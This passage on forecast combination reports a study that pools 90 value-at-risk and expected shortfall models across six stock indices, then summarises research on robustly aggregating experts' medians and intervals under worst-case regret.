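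The linear pool needs whole distributions, which only 23 of the models supplied. Each of the other 67 was represented by a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, chosen to match the model's VaR and shortfall as closely as possible.

The table shows the percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, which takes VaR and shortfall from the last 250 daily returns. The figures are averages over the six indices and five scores. The last two columns come from a repeat of the study with fitting windows of 900 days.

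| | 90 models, 1,800 days | 6 models, 1,800 days | 90 models, 900 days | 6 models, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the forecasts | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Linear pool | 14.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Median of the forecasts | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Same weights for VaR and shortfall, based on past scores | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Separate weights for VaR and the gap | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
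| Best recent single model | 13.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 17.1 |

The linear pool beat the plain average in all four columns, probably because the models tended to underestimate risk. Dropping the mildest forecasts before averaging also helped in the main test. In the main test with 90 models, the pool passed all 24 calibration tests (four per index), while the average failed three.

This is modest evidence for the pool. Chance alone would produce one failure in 24 tests, and a further test to identify the methods that might be best kept the plain average at least as often as the pool under every score. With 900-day windows and 14 or 27 models, the two averages differed by at most 0.3 points, and the plain average was ahead with 14 models.

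Weights mattered more than the kind of average when there were few models. With six models and 900-day windows, weights based on past scores gained about two points over either average, while the two averages differed by 0.2 points. Taylor and Wang chose the six for their variety and likely accuracy, so an analyst who chose less carefully might gain less.

The method with separate weights must estimate 178 weights for 90 models, but only 10 for six models. For the FTSE 100, it gave simple methods, such as quantiles of past returns, more weight in the gap than in the VaR. In the last column, picking the best recent model nearly matched the weighted combinations, so much of the gain came from avoiding the weaker models.

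### What medians and intervals leave out

A combiner with a long record of past forecasts can learn how to use the reported numbers. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study how to combine forecasts without such a record. Several experts report their medians, or central intervals with the same coverage, and the combiner must turn these into a single forecast of a quantity between 0 and 1 without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. They aim to minimise the worst possible regret, which is the extra squared error compared with someone who has all the experts' information and knows how it fits together.

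Without further assumptions, no rule beats always answering 0.5. Suppose the outcome is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they match, and each expert sees one coin. Each expert alone has even odds, although together they know the answer. Song and colleagues therefore assume that having other experts' information never makes an additional expert's information more valuable.

Under this assumption, the best rule for combining n medians is to start at 0.5 and move 1/n of the way to their average. If ten experts' medians average 0.8, the forecast is 0.53. The rule's worst-case regret is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5 and 0.45 for the plain average of the medians. Medians do so badly because they don't always reflect how strongly an expert believes something. For a yes-or-no outcome, experts who give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and 0.9 both have a median of 1.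 If the experts reported their means instead, the plain average would be the best rule, with a worst-case regret of 0.225.

Intervals help only if they are narrow. With n experts and coverage of 1/√n or more, the best rule is to ignore the reports and answer 0.5. For two experts this threshold is 71 per cent, so the usual 80 or 90 per cent intervals don't help by this standard. The best coverage is 37 per cent for two experts and 17 per cent for ten. Very wide intervals look the same whichever way an expert leans, and very narrow ones have the same weakness as medians.

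Song and colleagues did not test their rules on data. Their worst cases are extreme because the experts together know the outcome exactly, although each is unsure. Pooling ten analysts' information would not reveal tomorrow's stock return, so moving nine-tenths of the way back to the middle of the range would usually lose more information than it protects.
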